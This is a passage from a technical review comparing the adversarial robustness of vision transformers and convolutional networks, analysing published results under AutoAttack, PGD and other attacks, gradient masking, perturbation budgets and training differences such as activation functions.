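| ConvNeXt-S | 51.6% | 34.8% | 18.8% |
| ResNet50 | 45.8% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| T2T-ViT-14 | 40.4% | 30.4% | 18.2% |

The plain ViTs also lead on certified robustness, though ConvNeXt comes much closer to them than it did under AutoAttack. These guarantees apply to the whole system of noise, denoiser, classifier and vote. Even without an attack, ViT-S/16 with the denoiser classified 64.8% of noisy images correctly, compared with 47.8% for ResNet50. Shao and colleagues also found it harder to train a denoiser for the ResNets. Much of the certified gap may therefore reflect how well each classifier handles the random noise left after denoising.

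### Distance to the nearest error

Benz and colleagues also ran two minimum-norm attacks. The table gives the average ℓ2 change each attack needed. A larger number means a more robust model.

| Model | Pre-training beyond ImageNet | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | Yes | 0.468 | 0.425 |
| ViT-L/16 | Yes | 0.459 | 0.548 |
| ViT-B/16 | No | 0.408 | 0.308 |
| ViT-L/16 | No | 0.335 | 0.261 |
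| ResNet-50 | Yes | 0.380 | 0.149 |
| ResNet-50 | No | 0.371 | 0.287 |

Both attacks needed the largest changes to fool the pre-trained ViTs. But Carlini-Wagner, usually the stronger attack, needed larger changes than DeepFool on both ResNets, so its changes were probably well above the minimum needed. The smaller number in each row is therefore the better estimate of that minimum. By that estimate, fooling the pre-trained ViT-B/16 takes a change (0.425) about one and a half times as large as fooling the ordinary ResNet-50 does (0.287), and nearly three times as large as fooling the pre-trained ResNet-50 does (0.149).

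The ViTs trained only on ImageNet have little or no advantage. On average, it takes a 7% larger perturbation to make ViT-B/16 misclassify an image than ResNet-50, but a smaller one for ViT-L/16 on both attacks. If the averages count images misclassified from the start as zero, excluding those images would put ViT-L/16 ahead of ResNet-50, because ViT-L/16 had many more of them. The difference between these two models is small either way.

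Black-box attacks gave the same general ranking. The boundary attack uses only the predicted label to search for the smallest image change that keeps that label wrong. On 100 images, it needed an average ℓ2 change of 3.98 for ViT-B/16 and 7.41 for ViT-L/16, compared with 1.74 for ResNet-50. All three distances are several times the white-box distances, so they reflect the difficulty of searching without gradients more than the distance to the nearest misclassified image.

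A second black-box attack, Bandits, estimates the gradient from repeated queries. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, it succeeded on 91% of images for ViT-B/16, 81% for ViT-L/16 and 94% for ResNet-50. The test used only 100 images, so the difference between 91% and 94% could easily be chance, and the attack succeeded less often on the pre-trained ResNet-50 (85%) than on ViT-B/16. The families differed more clearly in the number of queries a successful attack needed, which averaged 1,307 for ViT-B/16, 2,558 for ViT-L/16 and 743 for ResNet-50.

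Benz and colleagues found no clear gap between ViTs and ResNets when a white-box attacker had to use a single perturbation for all images, with a budget of 10/255. The attack fooled the two pre-trained ViTs on 93.9% and 84.8% of images and four ResNets on 87.1% to 93.7%.

They also tested MLP-Mixer, which cuts images into patches but uses neither convolution nor attention. PGD at 0.3 levels succeeded about as often against its base version, trained only on ImageNet, as against ViT-B/16 (63.4% and 63.6%). A model can evidently have this kind of robustness without attention. Benz and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks are weaker partly because they respond to a pattern wherever it appears in the image.

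### Other norms and more hybrids

Aldahdooh and colleagues covered the widest range of norms. They used 1,000 ImageNet images that all ten models classified correctly, so the two definitions of success rate give the same result. The models were three plain ViTs, four hybrids (ViT-Res, two T2T-ViTs and TNT-S, which also runs a small transformer inside each patch) and three convolutional networks. They concluded that plain or hybrid transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, but which transformers did better depended on the attack.

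| Attack | Most robust models | Position of the ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ1 budget 400 | ViT-L, T2T-ViT-24, TNT-S | Behind these three |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2 | Hybrids | Behind hybrids and plain ViTs |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | ViT-L | Ahead of T2T-ViT-14, behind T2T-ViT-24 and TNT-S |
| FGSM, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | Hybrids | Ahead of ViT-S and ViT-B, behind ViT-L |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 1/255 | ViT-S | Ahead of ViT-B, ViT-Res and T2T-ViT-14, level with the rest |
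| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | ViT-B, ViT-L | Behind these two |
| AutoAttack, average over 1, 2 and 4/255 | ViT-S | Behind ViT-S |

A transformer ranked first in every row, but it was not always the same one. Comparing the best of seven transformers with two ResNets also favours the transformers, because there are more of them to choose from. The ℓ2 version of the Carlini-Wagner attack had similar success rates against every model except ViT-L, which was harder to fool, so the ranking for that attack mostly reflects how large and visible the changes to the images were.

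The ℓ0 results support this case less clearly. An attack that alters a few influential pixels succeeded on all the models. It changed less than 1% of the pixels in the plain ViTs' images and more in the convolutional networks' images, so the convolutional networks were harder to fool as measured by the ℓ0 norm. Aldahdooh and colleagues argue that the plain ViTs are more robust than the hybrids because the few pixels altered in the plain ViTs' images had to change a great deal.

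Simple image filters helped the ResNets more than the ViTs. After a PGD attack at 4/255, ResNet-50 was wrong on 98.7% of images and ViT-B on 99.5%. JPEG compression of the attacked images cut the error to 27.9% for ResNet-50 but only to 90.2% for ViT-B. When the attacker accounted for such filters, the error rose to 85.4% for ResNet-50 and 94.8% for ViT-B, which left the ResNet with a much smaller advantage.

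### The reply on unequal training

All the ImageNet comparisons above use classifiers that different teams trained in different ways, so the differences in robustness may come from the training rather than the architecture. Benz and colleagues concede that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors". Shao and colleagues defend using such models because the designers of each had tuned it separately, whereas a single recipe for all models might suit one family and hold another back. A recipe made for ResNets, for example, may not suit transformers.

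This is a reasonable defence if the question is which published model to use. It is weaker as evidence about architecture, because the designers mainly sought high clean accuracy, and two recipes with equal clean accuracy can produce very different robustness. Shao and colleagues' own results show this for the four models below, which all have the plain ViT-B/16 design, apart from an extra token in the distilled version.

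| Training of the B/16 model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| SAM, ImageNet only | 76.7% | 59.8% |
| DeiT recipe with a convolutional teacher | 81.8% | 42.7% |
| Pre-training on 14 million images | 75.7% | 39.8% |
| DeiT recipe without a teacher | 81.3% | 20.4% |

Differences in training alone changed robust accuracy by 39 points, more than the 35-point gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d. The weakest of the four still did better than every convolutional network in the test except SEResNet50, which suggests that architecture plays some role. But the fall to 20.4% also casts doubt on the case against hybrids, since T2T-ViT-24, which was also trained only on ImageNet, had almost the same robust accuracy (20.8%).

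### Defenders in 2025 and 2026

Recent statements of this view rely heavily on the early studies. *Hands-on Evaluation of Visual Transformers for Object Recognition and Detection* (2025) credits self-attention with making ViTs more durable under attack, and cites earlier work in which PGD and FGSM needed larger distortions to fool them. It adds that the advantage shrinks when convolutional networks receive similar training. *AMGAA*, a June 2026 paper on attacking transformers, cites a finding that ViTs can be more robust in certain settings, but calls the general claim controversial. The review *In Transformer We Trust?* (2026) treats the general claim as an early expectation that later tests did not support.

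Others argue more narrowly that transformers can become more robust with the right training. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) credits Dingeto and Kim (2024) with a regularisation method that makes ViTs more robust than convolutional networks.

New measurements do little to support the broad claim that transformers are more robust. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) reports attacks on a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/16 with clean accuracies of 80.1% and 80.0%. The ViT was slightly more accurate under AutoAttack (5.9% against 3.8%), but the ResNet was more accurate under PGD (9.7% against 5.1%). The reported image quality implies that the PGD perturbations were about three times as large as the AutoAttack ones, so the two attacks probably used different perturbation budgets.

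In the literature review of *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) repeat the claim that ViTs are naturally far more robust to gradient-based attacks. They tested two models on images of malaria-infected blood cells: a small Swin with its weights rounded to 8-bit integers, and MobileNetV3, a compact convolutional network. The Swin withstood single-step attacks, but PGD reduced both models to 0.00% accuracy.

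## The case that the advantage vanishes under larger budgets and stronger attacks

A strong enough attack reduces the accuracy of ordinary classifiers of both kinds to almost zero. Several research groups have therefore concluded that transformers are no more robust than convolutional networks, and that the advantage described above appears only under small budgets or weak attacks. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, Kim, Kim and Lee (2022) divide earlier studies into those that found transformers more robust and those that found the two families about equal.

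The argument combines two claims that need separate evidence, because larger budgets and stronger attacks don't always change the robustness gap in the same way. A larger budget allows larger perturbations, while a stronger attack is better at finding perturbations that cause misclassification within the same budget.

### Six attacks at 8 and 16 grey levels

The main evidence comes from *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, in which Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk attacked eight CIFAR-10 models and seven ImageNet models. They compared ViTs with ordinary ResNets and with BiT models, which are ResNets with the same pre-training as the ViTs. Each attack used 1,000 images that the model classified correctly. The ℓ∞ budget was 0.031 on CIFAR-10 (about 8 grey levels) and 0.062 on ImageNet (about 16).

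For some of the models, the table gives the percentage of these images that each still classified correctly. The models initially classified all of them correctly, so the ASR is 100% minus each figure.

| Model | FGSM | BPDA | MIM | PGD | Carlini-Wagner | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: ViT-L-16 | 56.3% | 28.7% | 5.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10: ViT-B-32 | 37.9% | 17.6% | 4.4% | 1.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
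| CIFAR-10: BiT-M-R101x3 | 85.2% | 17.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10: ResNet-56 | 23.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet: ViT-L-16 | 27.9% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet: BiT-M-R152x4 | 60.9% | 15.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet: ResNet-50 | 11.8% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

APGD and Carlini-Wagner reduced the accuracy of all 15 models to 0.0%, and no model kept more than 1.8% under PGD. Because the models classified none of the 1,000 images correctly under the first two attacks, their true accuracy under those attacks is probably below 0.3%. Mahmood and colleagues concluded that vision transformers offer no additional security against a white-box attacker.

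The models rank very differently under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, BiT-M-R101x3 was by far the most robust model against this attack, but 20 steps of PGD fooled it on every image. The FGSM order also changes between datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has images of the same size in 100 classes, the same BiT design came last with 1.2% accuracy, while ViT-L-16 kept 33.0%.

The ViTs withstood PGD on a few images, probably because of the attack's settings. Each of the 20 steps was one twentieth of the budget, so a pixel value that starts at its original level can reach the edge of the budget only if every step moves it in the same direction. Under APGD, which begins with much larger steps, the ViTs classified no images correctly.

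The Carlini-Wagner results are harder to interpret because the standard attack has no budget, and a score of 0.0% means little unless one was enforced. Mahmood and colleagues state that they applied the ℓ∞ limit to every attack, but their supplement defines this one by its usual ℓ2 formula and lists only a confidence of 50, a step size of one twentieth of the budget and 30 steps. It lists a budget for every other attack. The published version, *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples Supplemental Material* (2021), gives the same formula and also lists no budget for this attack.

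Mahmood and colleagues may have used the Carlini-Wagner logit margin as the loss in a PGD-style attack and clipped the result to the budget. Gonçalves and colleagues also report a Carlini-Wagner attack with 30 steps under an ℓ∞ budget. If Mahmood and colleagues instead ran the ℓ2 attack unchanged and checked the distances afterwards, a confidence of 50 would have made the changes to the images larger than necessary, and some would probably have exceeded the budget. Their conclusion doesn't depend on which attack they used, because APGD gave the same 0.0% within a stated budget.

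### A budget of one grey level

In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021), Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues used a much smaller ℓ∞ budget of one grey level. They attacked ViTs and ResNets of several sizes on 1,000 ImageNet images, using FGSM and eight steps of PGD, each one eighth of a grey level in size. They also varied the amount of training data, and found that which family was more robust depended on both the amount of data and the attack.

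| Training data | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | ViTs ahead of ResNets of similar size | ViTs further ahead |
| Pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k | ResNets ahead | ViTs ahead |
| Pre-training on 300 million images | Larger models mostly more robust | Little further gain above 300 million parameters |

In the first two rows, a weak attack can't explain the ViTs' lead, because they compared more favorably under the stronger attack than under FGSM. Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that the ViT's large patch layer makes a single gradient step unusually effective, but that this advantage for the attacker disappears over several steps. The BiT models' high FGSM scores on CIFAR-10 fit this pattern, since they are also pre-trained ResNets.

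An attack with eight steps of an eighth of a level each has the same weakness as the one with 20 small steps above, so APGD might have lowered all these accuracies, possibly by different amounts.

### Rankings across attack strengths

Kim and colleagues tested a wider range. They ran FGSM and PGD at five budgets from 0.1 to 8 grey levels, and Carlini-Wagner at six settings of the balance between distance and loss. To put the three attacks on one scale, they measured the size of each change by its peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 1,

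PSNR = −10 log₁₀(mean of δᵢ²)

in decibels, so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. If every value moves by the same amount, 50 dB corresponds to 0.8 grey levels, 40 dB to 2.5 levels and 30 dB to 8 levels.

Under PGD, the attack success rate was close to 100% for every model at low PSNR, and the models differed only above about 40 dB. Carlini-Wagner gave a similar pattern at higher PSNR. Under FGSM, the transformer DeiT-S was more robust than both ResNets above 40 dB but about equal to them between 30 and 35 dB. The ResNets were easier to fool overall, so these results agree with earlier studies that favoured transformers, but only for changes of up to a few grey levels.

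Which of two versions of the same architecture is more robust can also depend on the size of the perturbation. Kim and colleagues used their own pixel-value attack to compare a ViT-B that had extra pre-training with one trained only on ImageNet. The one with extra pre-training was more robust when the PSNR was below 45 dB, which corresponds to about 1.4 grey levels, and less robust above it. When they attacked an image's frequency components instead, the ResNets were more robust in some ranges, for reasons discussed in a later section.

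The gap nearly disappears under ADef, an attack that bends the image slightly instead of adding a change to each pixel value. When Shao and colleagues tested it, ViT-S/16 had a robust accuracy of 12.4%, and four convolutional networks had between 10.8% and 11.8%. They regard this as consistent with their PGD and AutoAttack results. The order is the same, but with 1,000 images the sampling error is about 2 points, so the test gives little reason to prefer either family.

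### Gradient masking and its tests

If gradient masking weakened the attacks on ViTs, the ViTs' lead at small budgets might not reflect greater robustness. Adversarial examples would still exist within the budget, and *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports that such examples are often easy to find once the attacker adapts the attack to the model.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They describe three forms:

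- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, for example because the defence includes an operation with no useful derivative.
- Stochastic gradients vary because the defence makes random choices when it classifies an image.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients are too small or too large for the attack to use.

*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that masking can also be unintentional, which matters here because nobody designed these classifiers as defences. A standard ViT is differentiable throughout and makes no random choices at test time, so the third form of masking is the most plausible. An overconfident network can produce it, as in the earlier example of the cat picture with logits multiplied by 100.

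Carlini and colleagues recommend several tests, and published results cover four of them.

| Test | Expected result without masking | Result for ordinary classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Use many steps instead of one | Lower accuracy | PGD beat FGSM on every model in Mahmood and colleagues |
| Enlarge the budget | Accuracy falls towards zero | AutoAttack at 0.01 left less than 1% on every model in Shao and colleagues |
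| Use an attack without gradients | Higher accuracy than under the best gradient attack | RayS left 0.0% to 22.9% on CIFAR-10, where APGD left 0.0% |
| Add more steps | Little further change | The loss levelled off for ViT-S/16 and ResNet-18 in Shao and colleagues |

RayS uses only the predicted label, and with up to 10,000 queries per image it reduced BiT-M-R101x3's accuracy to 3.7%, compared with 85.2% under FGSM. A gradient-free attack beating a gradient-based one is normally strong evidence of gradient masking, but PGD reduced accuracy to 0.0% using the same model's gradients. Those gradients are therefore useful if the attacker recomputes them at each step. FGSM failed because the gradient at the original image doesn't predict the loss 8 grey levels away.

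Mahmood and colleagues used BPDA to check for masking. When computing the gradient, BPDA replaces any operation that lacks a useful derivative with a smooth substitute. A ViT has no such operation, and BPDA was a weaker attack than PGD on every model, so its results provide little evidence either way. The 0.0% under APGD is better evidence, because it leaves no measured robustness for masking to explain. Whether masking occurs therefore matters only at small budgets, where the ViTs still classify many images correctly.

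Passing these tests doesn't rule out gradient masking. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers have come to treat a list of five common signs as sufficient, although some cases of masking don't show them. Carlini and colleagues likewise warn that their own checklist is neither necessary nor sufficient.

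A model can pass the usual tests for gradient masking even when PGD greatly overstates its robustness. When Gonçalves and colleagues added a module to a ResNet-18, the model's accuracy fell with more PGD steps and with larger budgets, and the gradient-free Square Attack was weaker than AutoAttack's three gradient-based attacks, all as expected without masking. Yet the model's accuracy was almost ten points lower under AutoAttack than under 100 steps of PGD.

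### From PGD to AutoAttack at the same budget

Shao and colleagues ran both PGD and AutoAttack on their publicly available ImageNet models, so their results show how much PGD missed. The next table gives robust accuracy at a budget of 0.001. The last column gives the budget at which PGD would have lowered accuracy as much as AutoAttack did at 0.001, estimated by linear interpolation between their published PGD results.

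| Model | PGD | AutoAttack | Drop in points | Equivalent PGD budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 55.4% | 48.1% | 7.3 | 0.0015 |
| ViT-B/16 | 48.9% | 39.8% | 9.1 | 0.0015 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 46.6% | 20.4% | 26.2 | 0.0026 |
| Swin-S | 40.0% | 7.9% | 32.1 | 0.0040 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 42.4% | 15.9% | 26.5 | 0.0025 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 28.2% | 13.2% | 15.0 | 0.0022 |

Elsewhere in the same paper, Shao and colleagues give PGD accuracies of 15.9% for ConvNeXt-S and 34.5% for MLP-Mixer at this budget. Both figures equal the AutoAttack results, so they are probably a copying error. The main PGD results are 42.4% and 41.9%.

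Swin-S looked much more robust than ResNet50-32x4d under PGD, but less robust under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack also cut ConvNeXt-S's lead over the same ResNet from 14.2 points to 2.7, but widened ViT-B/16's lead over ConvNeXt-S from 6.5 points to 23.9. Comparing the families with PGD alone would have overstated Swin's robustness and understated the gap between plain ViTs and ConvNeXt.

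A drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack proves that PGD missed adversarial examples. AutoAttack fooled Swin-S on about another third of the test images without using a larger budget, so the model's 40.0% accuracy under PGD greatly overstated its robustness.

A drop in accuracy under AutoAttack doesn't prove gradient masking. AutoAttack differs from plain PGD in its step sizes and losses, and it adds targeted attacks and a gradient-free search. Any of these differences could have caused the drop. In Croce and Hein's tests on adversarially trained models, changing the loss alone had a large effect. Separate results for the four attacks would help to identify the cause, but Shao and colleagues report only the combined accuracy. If Square Attack fooled Swin-S on many images that the gradient-based attacks couldn't, masking would be the likely explanation. If APGD accounted for most of the drop,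 poor settings or a poor loss in the PGD attack would be more likely.

Architecture alone also can't explain the size of the drop, since ViT-B/16 and DeiT-B/16 have the same design but one lost 9.1 points and the other 26.2. Even when the drop is small, the remaining accuracy may overstate robustness, because AutoAttack can miss adversarial examples too.

The effect of the budget is clearest for ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d because they have the same clean accuracy. The table shows the ViT's lead in percentage points.

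| Budget | In grey levels | Lead under PGD | Lead under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.26 | 27.2 | 34.9 |
| 0.003 | 0.77 | 21.4 | 5.8 |
| 0.005 | 1.28 | 9.0 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 2.55 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

At the smallest budget, the stronger attack increased the lead. At budgets of 0.003 and above, it removed most or all of the lead that remained under PGD. So for these two models, the advantage does vanish once the budget exceeds about one grey level, but a stronger attack does not always narrow the gap.

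### Budgets too small to save

Saving an image in an 8-bit file erases any change smaller than half a grey level (0.00196), including every change an attacker can make with a budget of 0.001. The largest gaps in the previous section were found at budgets below half a grey level, at 0.3 levels by Benz and colleagues and at 0.4 levels or less by Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues.

Under a budget of 0.003, a value that moves by the full amount changes by 0.77 levels. Saving the image rounds this to a whole level, or 0.0039, which exceeds the budget. The smallest ℓ∞ budget that allows any change in the saved image is therefore 1/255, the one that Bhojanapalli and colleagues chose.

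Shao and colleagues didn't test that budget, but it lies between two they did test, 0.003 and 0.005. Under AutoAttack at 0.003, ViT-S/16 had 6.0% accuracy and ResNet50-32x4d had 0.2%. At 0.005, the figures were 0.5% and 0.0%. The ViT's advantage is therefore a few percentage points at most against an attacker who has to save the image in a standard 8-bit file. The ViT-B/16 trained with SAM did better, but its accuracy still fell to 8.4% at 0.005.

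### Distance to the boundary as a reply

One can defend the small-budget results as measurements of distance rather than simulations of a practical attack. Carlini and colleagues accept the average or median distance to the nearest adversarial example as a definition of robustness. That distance can differ between two models even when it is less than half a grey level, because networks can compute with fractional pixel values even if image files don't store them.

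A large budget can hide such a difference completely. If one model can be fooled on every image by changing each pixel by at most one grey level, and another by at most two, both have 0% robust accuracy at a budget of 16 levels. Mahmood and colleagues showed that both families fail at the budgets they tested, but their results can't show that the two families fail at equally small perturbations.

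The AutoAttack results give rough estimates of the distances. A model's median distance, over the images it classified correctly before the attack, is the budget at which its robust accuracy falls to half its clean accuracy. The estimates below are linearly interpolated between the published budgets.

| Model | Estimated median ℓ∞ distance, in grey levels |
|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 0.37 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.28 |
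| DeiT-B/16 | 0.17 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 0.16 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 0.15 |
| Swin-S | 0.14 |

By this estimate, a typical image needs a change about 2.4 times as large to fool ViT-S/16 as to fool ResNet50-32x4d. This broadly agrees with the minimum-norm attacks of Benz and colleagues, which gave ratios of about 1.5 to 3 for pre-trained ViTs. The straight-line estimate is crude, but the published figures alone show that the median change needed is above 0.26 levels for the ViT and below 0.26 for the ResNet.

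How much this difference matters depends on why someone measures robustness. Carlini and colleagues' reasons include defending against a real attacker and testing the worst-case behaviour of a learning algorithm. Neither 0.37 nor 0.15 levels is useful for defence, because an attacker can easily change an image by several levels without anyone noticing. But a ratio of 2.4 is large enough to need an explanation if the aim is to study how networks behave.

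Attention alone isn't a sufficient one. Swin-S uses attention throughout and has the shortest estimated distance of the six models.

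## The case that training, not architecture, explains the difference

*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai, Mei and colleagues, 2021) argued that the early comparisons, including those by Shao and colleagues and by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, were unfair. A typical study compared a ResNet-50 with about 25 million parameters to a ViT-B with about 86 million. The two models also differed in their training data, number of epochs (passes over that data) and augmentation (random distortion of training images).

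### A matched pair

Bai and colleagues chose two models of similar size, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S (about 22 million parameters). They trained both on ImageNet alone for 100 epochs, a third of DeiT's usual schedule. Clean accuracy was almost equal, at 76.9% for ResNet-50 and 76.8% for DeiT-S.

They then ran AutoAttack on the 50,000-image ImageNet validation set. With perturbations of up to 0.001, ResNet-50 kept 17.8% accuracy and DeiT-S kept 22.1%. At 4/255, both fell to 0.0%.

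The transformer still led at the tiny budget, and with that many images, a 4.3-point lead is far too large to be chance. But it is much smaller than the 34.9-point gap between ViT-S/16 and ResNet50-32x4d in Shao and colleagues' test at the same budget. DeiT-S's 22.1% is close to the 20.4% that Shao and colleagues found for a larger DeiT trained without a teacher, which suggests that much of the earlier gap came from how the plain ViTs were trained. Bai and colleagues did not look for the cause of the remaining 4.3 points. They turned to adversarial training because both models failed completely at the standard budget.

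### Adversarial training, one change at a time

The training attacks used a single step of PGD, at a budget of 4/255, to save computation. This worked for ResNet-50, but DeiT-S had only about 4% accuracy under five steps of PGD.

Bai and colleagues blamed DeiT's data augmentation, which combines RandAugment (random edits such as rotations and colour changes), MixUp (blending two images) and CutMix (pasting part of one image into another). Adding an attack to these changes apparently made the images too hard to learn from. When the researchers gradually increased the augmentation strength over the first ten epochs, DeiT-S reached about 44% on the same test.

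The transformer, DeiT, now had 40.32% accuracy under 100 steps of PGD, compared with 32.26% for the ResNet. Bai and colleagues tried to close the gap by applying parts of DeiT's recipe to ResNet-50. Training collapsed with DeiT's optimiser, AdamW. It was unstable with DeiT's augmentation, and some of those runs also collapsed. Replacing the ResNet's activation function, ReLU, with GELU, which DeiT uses, did work.

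| Model | Activation | Clean accuracy | PGD, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ReLU | 66.77% | 32.26% | 26.41% |
| ResNet-50 | GELU | 67.38% | 40.27% | 35.51% |
| DeiT-S | GELU | 66.50% | 40.32% | 35.50% |

GELU added 9.1 points under AutoAttack and brought the ResNet level with the transformer.

### Why a smooth activation helps

An activation function transforms each number a layer produces before it reaches the next layer. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. GELU multiplies x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x, which gives a similar curve without ReLU's sharp corner at zero.

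ReLU's corner at zero matters because attacks follow gradients. When a unit's input is −0.01, ReLU's slope is 0, so the unit contributes nothing to the gradient with respect to the image, although a tiny change to the image would switch it on. At +0.01 the slope is 1. GELU's slopes at the same two points are 0.49 and 0.51, so the gradient at the starting image better predicts how the network responds to nearby images. A single-step attack uses only that one gradient. If the gradient is a poor predictor, the inner maximisation in adversarial training finds weak adversarial examples, and the network trains on images that are too easy.

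Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020) proposed this explanation in *Smooth Adversarial Training* and tested it on a ResNet-50. The network still used ReLU to compute its outputs, but some of the gradient calculations during training used the slope of softplus, a smooth function, in place of ReLU's.

| Where training used the smooth slope | Clean accuracy | PGD, 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
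| Attack only | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Weight updates only | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Improving the inner maximisation, which generates the attacks used in training, helps, but improving the weight updates helps nearly twice as much. Using softplus to compute the outputs as well raised robust accuracy to 38.7%, and SiLU, another smooth function, reached 42.3%. Xie and colleagues also varied ELU, an activation that is smooth at one setting and has a corner at the others. Robust accuracy fell steadily from 41.1% to about 33% as the corner became sharper.

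The effect was much weaker on CIFAR-10. Replacing ReLU with GELU raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack by only 0.7 points, and switching to SiLU or ELU lowered it considerably.

### Smoothness or curvature

Later work suggests that smoothness is not quite the right property. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step attack instead of a single-step one. At the best checkpoint from each run, accuracy under PGD was 51.06% with ReLU and 50.15% with GELU, which is smooth.

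The networks did differ in how much they overfit. By the end of training, the ReLU network was 33 points more accurate on attacked training images than on attacked test images, while the gap for SiLU was 7 points. Singla and colleagues attributed SiLU's smaller gap to its low curvature, meaning a small maximum second derivative. They found the same benefit with a version of Leaky ReLU that has a corner but only a slight change of slope there.

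Yu, Su and Zhu (2026), in *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, varied the curvature directly. One of their activation functions is

σ(x) = x / (1 + e^(−αx))

whose second derivative is largest at zero, where it equals α/2. With α = 1 this is SiLU, and as α grows the curve approaches ReLU. Robust accuracy peaked when the maximum second derivative was between 4 and 10, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and with three methods of adversarial training. The best activation is thus something like a ReLU with a slightly rounded corner.

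| Activation | Maximum second derivative | AutoAttack, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| SiLU | 0.5 | 48.08% |
| GELU | 0.8 | 51.69% |
| Tuned function | 7 | 54.79% |
| ReLU | Infinite | 51.37% |

Yu, Su and Zhu argue that too little curvature leaves the network almost linear, while too much makes the loss change sharply when the weights shift, which tends to accompany poor performance on new images. Their measurements of this sharpness fit the argument but come from networks trained without attacks. They also trained each setting only once and tested only convolutional networks.

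GELU therefore beat ReLU by 9.1 points in Bai and colleagues' test and by 0.3 in this one. The dataset probably accounts for some of the difference, and the single-step training attack may account for more. Singh and colleagues list another group's ResNet-50, trained on ImageNet with three attack steps, as having 33.18% accuracy under AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues' ReLU network had 26.41%, though the two networks may also differ in other training details. With a stronger training attack, ReLU might have limited the ResNet's robustness much less.

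### What the tie depends on

Bai and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can match transformers if they "properly adopt Transformers' training recipes". In the pair that tied, however, the ResNet had adopted only the transformer's GELU activation. It still used the SGD optimiser and no strong augmentation, whereas DeiT-S used AdamW and all three kinds of augmentation. Later papers sometimes overlook this difference. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025), for example, says the study unified all training hyperparameters, optimisers and augmentation schedules, but the study did not do so for this pair.

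Training both models with the same recipe gives a different answer, which depends on the recipe. When Bai and colleagues trained DeiT-S with the ResNet's recipe, its accuracy under 100-step PGD was only 31.9%, compared with 40.27% for the GELU ResNet. With the transformer's recipe, the transformer is more robust because the ResNet doesn't train reliably. The two tie when each has a recipe that suits it, and Shao and colleagues had made a similar argument for using separately tuned public models.

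A more basic problem with calling this a training effect is that the activation function stays in the network and runs on every image it classifies, while a training recipe ends once the weights are set. Xie and colleagues describe the switch as a change to the architecture. The experiment therefore found that a small architectural detail unrelated to attention accounted for 9.1 points, which is a good argument against crediting attention with the transformer's lead but isn't evidence that architecture doesn't matter.

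The same paper shows a training effect more cleanly with the Texture Patch Attack, though this attack falls outside the usual norms. It covers up to 10% of the picture with textured patches and needs no gradients. Without adversarial training, ResNet-50 kept 19.7% accuracy and DeiT-S 47.7%. Adding CutMix to the ResNet's training raised its accuracy to 49.1%, and CutMix with RandAugment raised it to 52.4%, with no change to the network. Bai and colleagues did not report the equivalent test for gradient-based attacks on ordinary models. They did train a ResNet-50 with the whole DeiT recipe, reaching 76.3% clean accuracy, but used it only to study natural changes such as blur and unusual styles. Running AutoAttack on that network at 0.001 would have shown whether the recipe explains the 4.3-point gap.

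The near-tie is also partly luck. The difference between 35.51% and 35.50% is about five images in 50,000, much less than one would expect between two training runs of the same network. On a standard subset of 5,000 images, Singh and colleagues measured 35.54% for the ResNet and 36.56% for the transformer, and found the transformer much further ahead in other norms. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal, 2022) reports that DeiT-S reached 32.70% when trained with heavy augmentation from the start and 37.90% with a lighter recipe.

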